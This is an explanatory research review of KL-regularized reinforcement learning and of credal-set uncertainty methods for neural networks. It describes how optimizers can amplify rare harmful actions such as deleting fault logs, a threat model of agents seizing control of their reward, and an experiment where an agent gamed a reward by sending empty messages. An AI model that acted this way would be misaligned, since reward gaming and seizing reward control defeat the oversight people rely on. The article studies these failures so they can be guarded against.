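Training an imitator keeps the KL divergence from the people it imitates to the imitator small. The penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the imitator small. Neither limits the divergence from the agent to the people, which is what matters for safety. Suppose engineers never delete their company's fault logs, but a model that imitates them does so 1% of the time. The divergence from the engineers to the model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If an agent copies the model exactly, the divergence from the agent to the model is zero. But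 the agent then sometimes deletes the logs, which the engineers never do, so the divergence from the agent to the engineers is infinite.

An agent that deletes the logs 1% of the time may be tolerable. The greater danger is that an optimizer will find small probabilities of harmful actions like this one and increase them.

### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior over every program that might generate the demonstrators' actions. Let E be an event that has never happened. For each program that fits the demonstrations, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the demonstrators will pursue the agent's reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight is 2^(−Δ) times the first one's, and no demonstration before E can change that ratio. When E happens,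 the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the demonstrators starting to pursue the agent's reward.

The same kind of ambiguity helped keep Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent safe, because the agent had reason to avoid novelty when it couldn't rule out a doomsday model. The Bayesian imitator averages over its models instead of assuming the worst, so a model it can't rule out reduces the penalty for bad behaviour.

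The main theorem concerns any utility function U, any unprecedented event E and any target value v below the highest achievable value. When E happens, there is a policy π that is worth more than v and whose divergence from the imitator ξ over the rest of its life, in bits, satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))

Here h is the history so far, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for something:

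- K(U) is for calculating the utility function, and is small if utility is just the sum of the rewards.
- K(E) is for recognizing the event.
- K(v × ξ(h)) is for a number that tells the search for a good policy when to stop, namely the target value times the probability that the imitator gave to the history. A suitable choice of v can make this number simple.
- The constant d covers the remaining code, such as the search itself and Bayes' rule. It doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent lives.

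Suppose the terms add up to 40 bits, and the imitator gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of about one in a trillion. The agent can adopt the plan with certainty at a KL divergence of 40 bits, or about 28 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). A quantilizer that chooses among whole plans with q = 0.001 would adopt it at most once in a billion times. The KL-regularized agent can also imitate the base policy, with zero KL divergence, until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and then use its whole KL allowance.

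The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly the highest possible value fits within a modest allowance for departing from the base policy. That is dangerous if an agent can reach such values only through unsafe strategies, such as seizing control of the reward, and is clever enough to find those strategies. Cohen and colleagues consider this fairly plausible for advanced agents, but they assume it here.

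More training data hardly helps, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. With more data, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In their proof, the event is reaching a particular time step. "This is step 10^100" is a short description, and there is always another round number ahead. Many of these steps lie beyond the life of any real agent, but any step number up to a trillion can be written in about 40 bits plus a little overhead, so even an agent with a limited life will encounter simple unprecedented events. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since unprecedented road conditions keep occurring despite enormous datasets.

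Some other measures of distance are worse than KL divergence. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent allowed a total variation distance of 5% from the base policy can move 5% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy and never takes that action. Keeping KL divergence finite at least rules out anything the base policy never does.

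### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral was both the student and the base policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive another model judged the reply to be. A fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word) had worked badly, because the agent ignored it once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

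With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a long exchange of empty messages earns a steady reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

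GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less optimization.

| Pair of teachers | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

If an agent always follows a strategy and stays within a budget of 10 nats, that strategy must have a probability of at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. However, nobody measured how often such conversations occur in the training data.

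Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget didn't make the agent more human-like. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour, because most of the divergence needed to produce it occurs at the start.

The evidence is limited to one task and seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. They also say that Mixtral and their training were too weak to test the theorem directly. Silence is simple, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning the most reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that nearly optimal strategies are simple. It does support the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour with little divergence from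 the base policy, though the behaviour here was only rudeness from a teacher, which is far from catastrophic.

Imitators can also have the opposite fault of being too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied neural networks that imitate experts at simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Away from the demonstrations, the networks became almost certain of one action. If the spread of an imitator's predictions shrinks to a tenth, the penalty for a given departure from its average action grows about a hundredfold. The agent then has to follow a poor guess, and its training becomes slow and unstable. Agents performed much better when their imitators became less certain in unfamiliar situations. But greater uncertainty also weakens the penalty in those situations, where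 Cohen and colleagues want the strongest protection.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose regularizing the agent to a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. The imitator keeps a credal set of plausible models of the demonstrator, selected by the same rule as in the credal-set guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with a probability equal to the remainder.

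| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Tune the settings | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Delete the fault logs | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 20% |

A Bayesian imitator with equal weight on both models would delete the logs 10% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never deletes them, because model A assigns zero probability to the engineers deleting them.

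If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lower probabilities in the base policy mean a larger KL divergence, so

KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator)

An agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the demonstrator, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee. As with the guardrail, a small enough threshold for including models makes it likely that the true model stays in the set. The agent may still amplify anything the demonstrator occasionally does.

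However, it is possible that no action fits the budget, so the agent must be able to decline to act, and a human should be available when it does. The cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time, so requests become rarer, but there can still be many of them. For example, a probability of t^(−0.34) at step t would meet this condition and lead to about 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

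The proposal is untested because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation. An ensemble could stand in for the credal set, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may prevent an agent from performing at the highest levels.

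### When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

A KL penalty is unreliable if the proxy reward is sometimes wrong by an enormous amount, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

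An agent can exploit such errors by raising the probability that X exceeds t to c/t and otherwise behaving like the base policy. Its average error then rises by about c or more, because each of these outcomes adds at least t. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / Pr(X > t)]

where Pr(X > t) is the probability under the base policy. The table shows the result for c = 10 with one heavy-tailed distribution and one light-tailed one.

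| Level t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if Pr(X > t) is t^(−3) | KL if Pr(X > t) is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can gain the same proxy reward for an ever smaller penalty by looking for rarer and larger errors. If the true value is light-tailed, its average approaches the base policy's average as the divergence approaches zero. The agent then has a very high proxy reward but is no more useful than the policy it started from. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

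"Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit. Actual disasters can follow if losses in true value are also heavy-tailed, because by the same calculation a policy that diverges only slightly from the base policy can then be arbitrarily harmful. Kwa and colleagues show that choosing at random among outcomes whose proxy reward is above a high threshold, as a quantilizer does, also brings no benefit in the limit if the errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of the true value. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but its advantage over the base policy disappears as q shrinks.

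If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the agent's true value as high as desired. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined two open reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

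This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But there are more than 10^2000 possible texts, so the search could have missed some with extreme scores, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The errors are probably not independent of the true value, since earlier experiments found that training too long against a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on human preferences has worked.

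Designers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward, but that can cause other mistakes. For example, a share-trading agent with a bounded reward may have no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming an enormous one.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another response is to penalize rare actions more heavily. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the base policy's, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

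χ²(π‖p) = E_π[π(a)/p(a)] − 1

If an agent raises an action's probability from one in a million under the base policy to 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If it adopts the reward-seeking plan, to which the Bayesian imitator assigned a probability of one in a trillion, the KL divergence is about 28 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about a trillion.

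Limiting the χ² divergence from the base policy also helps with heavy tails. An agent can't raise its average error by more than σ × √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. Unless the tail is so heavy that σ is infinite, a given rise in average error therefore requires a minimum divergence, however rare the errors the agent exploits. But designers still have to estimate σ, as they do a quantilizer's k, and a realistic sample may miss the rare errors that matter most.

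Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related guarantee. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy, with r above zero. Then

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where the gains are improvements on the base policy and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under it. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a divergence of 1, the true reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4, the true reward may fall by a quarter of one.

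The divergence in this theorem compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. This matters because small changes in an agent's actions can add up to large changes in the states it reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

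Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five simulated tasks. In the language model task, they used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Policy | True reward, language model | True reward, glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, actions only | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | 16.94 | −74.8 |
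| KL, states and actions | same as for actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | same as for actions | −47.6 |

Using a penalty at all made the largest difference, and in the glucose task it also mattered whether the penalty covered states. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less. For the language model, the gap between the two was 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs. The table also shows each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which real developers wouldn't have. Chi-squared did tend to work over a wider range of strengths.

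*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO's formula uses ln z, where z is a response's new probability divided by its old one. The paper's method, χPO, replaces ln z with z + ln z, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL one. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has strength λ, the best policy under χPO makes no response more than about 1 + R/λ times as likely as before. When R is ten times λ, this limit is about 11, compared with about 22,000 for KL alone.

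They illustrate the benefit with a choice between four responses. An ordinary response has a reward of 0.5 and a base probability of 50%. Two rare responses, one good and one bad, have rewards of 1 and 0 and a base probability of 0.5% each. The fourth response also has a reward of 0. With 100 pairs of training examples, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the model may then mistake the bad one for the good one. If this happens with λ = 0.1, DPO would give the bad response a probability of about 60%, while χPO would give it about 3% and the ordinary response 93%. A stronger penalty helps DPO, but the ordinary response still gets at most about 83%, because the penalty also holds the model closer to the base policy's poor responses.

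Huang and colleagues prove that χPO performs comparably to any policy whose responses the training data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. The method is pessimistic because it discounts high estimated rewards for responses that are rare in the training data. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best regularized policy, and choosing the ideal λ requires information that developers don't have.

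### What training methods use now

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that every cutting-edge language model was regularized to a predictive base policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this regularization as typical for training on human preferences.

The penalty is less necessary when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls training with such rewards the dominant way to improve reasoning and treats the penalty as one design choice among several. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model averaged 53.4% accuracy on mathematical tests when trained with a KL penalty and 54.0% when trained without one. This shows that the penalty isn't necessary for good scores on such tasks, but the comparison didn't test safety.

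Some methods keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the current model, so that training changes the model gradually. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far as the reference. In its experiments, a KL penalty could let the model abandon valid ways of reasoning, because the usual form penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference but not the loss of good ones. A very strong penalty kept training stable but left the model too little freedom to improve.

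Updating the reference policy during training may make training more stable, but it doesn't keep the agent close to a trusted policy. If each round can make an action up to ten times as likely, six rounds can raise its probability from one in a million to nearly one. None of these works documents how the leading AI companies train their newest models, so they don't show how many of those models still have a fixed reference.

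## How can a neural network represent an imprecise credence?

The agents and monitors described so far are given a credal set. An AI system built from neural networks has to get one from training, but a standard network doesn't produce one. It produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class of input, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

A network might output a 50% chance that an action does harm because it has learned from thousands of similar actions, half of which did harm. It might also output 50% when it has never encountered anything similar, and the number is little more than a guess. Researchers call the uncertainty in the first case aleatoric, which means that it comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the network gets. The uncertainty in the second case is epistemic, which means that more data could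 reduce it.

Several networks together can represent an imprecise credence as the range of their estimates. If three networks output probabilities of harm of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, the average is about 0.12 and the range is 0.02 to 0.30. If all three output 0.12, the average would be about the same, but the range would contain only that value.

### Reading an ensemble as a credal set

To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and to differ more on other inputs. The set of all weighted averages of their outputs, called the convex hull, can serve as a credal set. The lower expectation over this set is the lowest expectation given by any single network's output.

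*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) uses a larger set. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and includes every distribution that stays within all of these limits. With two classes, this "box" is the same as the hull. With more classes, it can combine the worst parts of different members' predictions:

| Distribution | No harm | Minor harm (−10) | Serious harm (−100) | Expected value |
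|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 90% | 2% | 8% | −8.2 |
| Second member | 70% | 28% | 2% | −4.8 |
| Worst in the box | 70% | 22% | 8% | −10.2 |

The wrapper can also reduce the box to a single distribution by moving each class's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower limit to its upper limit. In the example with three networks, this gives a 0.16 chance of harm instead of the average of 0.12.

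Neither the hull nor the box has any guarantee of containing the true probability. The range covers whatever the members happened to predict.

### Putting a number on the disagreement

Developers often want a single score for how ignorant a network is about an input. Most scores use entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

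Entropy is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty for a credal set is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. For ordinary ensembles, researchers more often use mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. A zero-one measure is how much less probability members assign, on average, to the ensemble's most likely class than to their own.

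| Measure for 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 | Calculation | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range | 0.30 − 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Upper minus lower entropy | 0.88 − 0.14 | 0.74 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.54 − 0.44 | 0.10 bits |
| Zero-one | every member's most likely class is "no harm" | 0 |

The zero-one measure is zero, although one member assigns harm 15 times the probability that another does. The entropy difference can fall even when the range widens. It is 0.74 for a range from 0.02 to 0.30, but only 0.12 for the wider range from 0.30 to 0.70, where entropy varies only between 0.88 and 1 bit. A designer who cares about the highest plausible chance of harm should therefore look at the range itself. With many classes, the natural counterpart of width is the volume of the credal set, but *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) cites a finding that volume is of limited use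 there.

### Training a network to output intervals

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, build the interval into each network. For each class i, the network outputs a midpoint mᵢ and a half-length hᵢ. A modified softmax turns them into a lower and an upper probability:

lower = e^(mᵢ − hᵢ) / (e^(mᵢ − hᵢ) + Σ e^(mₖ)), upper = e^(mᵢ + hᵢ) / (e^(mᵢ + hᵢ) + Σ e^(mₖ))

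where the sums run over the other classes. If harm has a midpoint of −2 and a half-length of 1, and "no harm" has a midpoint of 0, the probability of harm runs from about 5% to 27%.

Training fits the upper probabilities to every example, as in an ordinary network, but fits the lower probabilities only to the fraction δ of each batch that the network currently predicts worst. These hard examples serve as a proxy for future data that differ from the training data, so a wide interval should mean that the prediction depends on future data resembling the training data.

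A credal deep ensemble combines several such networks by averaging their lower limits and averaging their upper limits. This keeps the combined range from growing with every added network, but it can hide an outlier. If three networks give ranges of 1–5%, 2–10% and 20–40%, the averaged range is about 8–18%, which does not overlap the third network's range.

### Pushing a single network until it stops fitting

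An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much training as one, which is too much for the largest models. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) get intervals from an already trained network. They add a constant t to the logit of one class for every input, and find how far they can raise or lower t before the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction α of its original value. The class's probabilities at these two limits are the ends of its interval.

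Suppose the agent that installs updates on a company's servers has seen 20 updates, six of them faulty, and its network assigns every update the same 30% chance of a fault.

| Data | α | Range for the chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 6 faulty out of 20 | 0.5 | 19% to 43% |
| 6 faulty out of 20 | 0.1 | 12% to 54% |
| 60 faulty out of 200 | 0.1 | 23% to 37% |

The intervals have a clear meaning, and they narrow as data accumulate. But because t is the same for every input, an interval doesn't widen when an input is unfamiliar. If t can be anything from −1 to 1, a probability of 50% becomes 27% to 73%, while 99.9% becomes 99.7% to 99.96%. A network that gives a wrong answer a very high probability on a new kind of input therefore gets a narrow range around that probability.

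### Starting from several priors

Credal Bayesian deep learning is closest to the credal sets of the earlier theory. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Its predictions depend on a prior over the weights and on a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the labels for those weights. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) starts with a finite set of priors and a finite set of likelihoods. The method trains a network for each combination of prior and likelihood and takes the convex hull of the results (*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, 2024). Four priors and three likelihoods would require 12 Bayesian networks, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary network.

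An old objection to credal sets is that an agent whose set contains every prior can never learn. Caprio and colleagues avoid this by generating their sets from a few distributions, which someone has to choose. The review reports that the resulting predictions most probably contain the correct one, but this can't be relied on if all the chosen priors and likelihoods are badly wrong.

### A guarantee from held-out data

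Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network being any good. It uses the network's errors on held-out data to decide how wide its sets should be. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, apply it to credal sets in four steps:

1. Collect examples whose labels are probability distributions, such as the shares of 100 people who chose each answer.
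2. Train a network on some of them to predict these distributions.
3. On the remaining examples, measure the distance between each prediction and the true distribution.
4. For a new input, include every distribution within a certain distance of the network's prediction.

For the range to be right 90% of the time with 99 held-out examples, the designers use the 90th smallest distance. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If the 90th smallest distance is 0.15, a predicted 12% chance of harm becomes a range of 0 to 27%.

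Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Over ten random splits of the data, the sets contained the distribution of these judgments at least as often as the theory guarantees.

However, the guarantee is only an average over inputs. If one input in ten is rare, sets that are right for 95% of common inputs and 45% of rare ones still meet a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds when new inputs come from a different source, and an unprecedented action is the extreme case. With the simplest distance measure, the sets extend equally far from every prediction, so their size shows how wrong the network usually is but gives almost no information about the particular input.

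The labels also limit the guarantee, because nobody can observe the true probability that a new action will do harm, and most datasets give only one outcome for each example. When labels come from a few annotators, the guarantee covers the share of annotators who chose each label. Extending it to the true probabilities requires a limit on how far those shares can differ from them, which Javanmardi and colleagues acknowledge is hard to set. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method that turns a credal set of unknown quality into a set of possible outcomes with a similar guarantee, so designers can correct for an unreliable ensemble without relying on its range of probabilities.

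### How well do the sets detect unfamiliar inputs?

Since nobody knows how much epistemic uncertainty a network should have, researchers usually test whether it has more on unfamiliar inputs. They train it on one collection of images, mix in images from another for the test, and calculate how often a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one (guessing would give 50%).

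In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a similar number on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table shows the results for images very unlike the training data.

| Method | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.9% | 91.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Credal wrapper | 82.8% | 95.2% |
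| Credal Bayesian networks | 82.3% | 89.8% |
| Decalibration | 67.8% | 60.0% |

On ImageNet, most of the improvement comes from using an ensemble, and treating the ensemble as a credal set adds less than a point. On CIFAR-10, the credal wrapper adds more than the ensemble does. Decalibration does worse than the single network it starts from, although its inventors, some of whom also worked on this benchmark, had found it only slightly worse than ensembles. It may do worse here partly because it applies a fixed shift regardless of how unfamiliar an input is.

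The choice of uncertainty measure can matter more than the method used to represent the uncertainty. When the deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect images from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset, it scored 90.1% with mutual information and 79.9% with the zero-one measure. The zero-one measure does worse because the ensemble's members usually agree on the most likely class, even for unfamiliar images.

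Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object to ordinary ensembles because their members differ only through randomness in training. They train each member for a different degree of change between training data and future data. In a five-member ensemble, the members learn from the hardest 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each batch. An ensemble of 20 such networks, trained on CIFAR-10, beat a standard deep ensemble on all five unfamiliar datasets by 1.9 to 3.5 points. On one of them, photographs of house numbers, it scored 97.4% against 94.8%.

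The method also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.51 to 0.38 percentage points. These figures are for the average of the members' predictions, because researchers haven't settled how to define calibration for a whole credal set.

Training five members took 6,568 seconds on one graphics processor, about 5% longer than training an ordinary ensemble of the same size. Predictions for a batch of test images took about two seconds, and the search for the highest and lowest entropies took another 116. A rival method that uses the convex hull needed 308 seconds for that search. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reduces the computation needed for prediction by training one interval network to imitate an ensemble, but describes likely problems with 100 or more classes, because most of the probabilities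 to imitate are then close to zero.

### How often do the sets contain the truth?

Detection tests check only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would leave the results unchanged. The worst-case rule also needs the values to be accurate, because it uses the actual ends of the range. A network that puts the highest chance of harm at 0.1% for familiar actions and 1% for unfamiliar ones separates them perfectly, but relying on the 1% is dangerous if the true figure is 20%.

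Hofman and colleagues tested coverage directly, using images that many people had labelled. They counted how often the credal set contained the distribution of people's labels for an image. With ten networks, the credal wrapper's set contained that distribution for 3% of microscope images of mouse bone, 23% of MRI scans and 30% of synthetic shapes. Its intervals were 12 to 14 percentage points wide on average. Another credal method covered 83% of the MRI scans, but its intervals averaged 67 points, which is too wide to guide many decisions.

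These figures somewhat understate how well the ranges perform. The mouse-bone images had about 15 labels each, so the share of people who chose each class is only an estimate. If everyone chose the same class, its share is 100%, and a range of 80% to 99% counts as a failure. Even so, coverage this low is strong evidence against treating the spread of a small ensemble as the set of all plausible probabilities. A designer could widen the range until it covered enough held-out examples, as conformal prediction does, but that coverage would only extend to inputs like those examples.

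Another of the benchmark's tests casts doubt on what the scores measure. If epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data can remove, a network should learn fastest by requesting labels for the examples where this uncertainty is highest. On a synthetic dataset of numerical features, a deep ensemble that chose examples this way averaged 78.3% accuracy, while a single network given random examples reached 87.5%. Choosing examples by total uncertainty, which includes randomness, usually worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the problem may be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the principle of choosing examples by it.

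### Does a language model know what it doesn't know?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, but those probabilities depend on how an answer might be worded as well as on the facts. For example, a model may have a high credence that an update is safe but split its next-token probability between "Yes" and "The update", because either could begin the answer.

Semantic entropy removes much of this effect. The program samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups the answers that imply each other. The score is the entropy across these groups. Suppose ten differently worded answers fall into two groups, six meaning that an update is safe and four that it isn't. Counting every wording separately gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, while counting meanings gives 0.97. Spectral entropy avoids strict groups by representing each answer as a list of numbers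 and measuring how varied the lists are.

Both methods estimate total uncertainty, so neither separates a model's ignorance from randomness in the outcome. If a model is asked how a fair coin will land and answers "heads" half the time, it scores a full bit of uncertainty, even though nothing it could learn would improve its prediction. More worryingly, a model that gives the same false answer every time scores zero, because the methods measure how much a model's answers vary beyond differences in wording.

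Input clarification tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by adding different clarifications to a question and checking whether the answers change. If they do, the original question was ambiguous. Any variation that remains after clarification counts as the model's own uncertainty. This works for a question such as "Is the update safe?" when the user hasn't named the update. It doesn't help with the coin, which stays random however precise the question is. *probly* includes all three methods, but its experiment with a language model measured how fast they run, not whether they detect ignorance.

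An ensemble of separately trained language models would measure disagreement more directly, but training one would be extremely expensive. Developers can instead attach several small sets of trainable weights to one large model, but the resulting members share nearly everything they have learned. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a finding by Kirsch (2025) that even nominally independent large models may behave like an ensemble of far fewer models, because parts of each already act as an ensemble. Their disagreement can then collapse even though the models know no more than before.

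### When every member makes the same mistake

Shared errors are a problem for small networks too. If every faulty update in the training data came from one supplier, all the members may learn to recognize that supplier instead of the faults. They might then put the chance of a fault between 0.5% and 1.5% for a faulty update from another supplier, and both the low average and the narrow range would be reassuring.

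Wang and colleagues' emphasis on hard examples could help only if the data included a few faulty updates from other suppliers, which would be among the hardest examples. Designers could also vary the networks' structure or collect new data, but they would need some idea of what the existing data left out. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) adds that existing credal networks are all built on the assumption that their training labels are precise, so a mistake in the labels can mislead every member too.

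Defenders of ensembles can reply that disagreement is still useful evidence. If the members give widely different answers, at least some must be wrong, which a single network's answer would not show. Agreement is weaker evidence because the members may share the same error. Ensembles are therefore more useful for detecting possible danger than for establishing that an action is safe.

### Can training teach a network how ignorant it is?

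Some methods train a single network, instead of an ensemble, to represent its own epistemic uncertainty. The network outputs a second-order distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the chance of harm. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that training on ordinary examples doesn't reliably make this distribution match the network's actual epistemic uncertainty.

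Suppose half of all actions of some kind do harm. One network gives the chance of harm as 50%, with certainty. Another gives it as either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. Each training example records only whether harm occurred, and both outputs make harm 50% likely overall. If training scores this overall probability, the two networks always receive the same score, so training doesn't favour the one that represents its uncertainty more accurately.

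Training could instead score each possible value separately and average the results. The usual penalty for an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability it received, so the certain network pays 1 bit per example. The other pays

½ × log₂(1/0.3) + ½ × log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 1.13 bits

The certain network scores better, and would even if it had seen only two examples. This scoring method therefore rewards a network for expressing more certainty than its evidence supports.

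Developers can add a penalty for too much certainty, but then the strength of the penalty determines how much uncertainty the network represents. Bengs and colleagues argue more broadly that most methods have settings that directly control the amount of epistemic uncertainty, so that amount is largely arbitrary. Their criticism fits the benchmark results, in which two methods that train second-order distributions scored 74.3% and 56.4% at detecting very unfamiliar images on ImageNet, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary network.

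The interval networks of Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues don't output second-order distributions, but the width of their intervals also depends on a setting, δ. They report that the lower and upper probabilities are equal if δ is 1, and a smaller δ produces wider intervals. δ reflects the designers' guess about how much the future will differ from the past, which the training data can't confirm. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that their ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ones did, scoring 78.6% against 73.8% when trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on images of house numbers.

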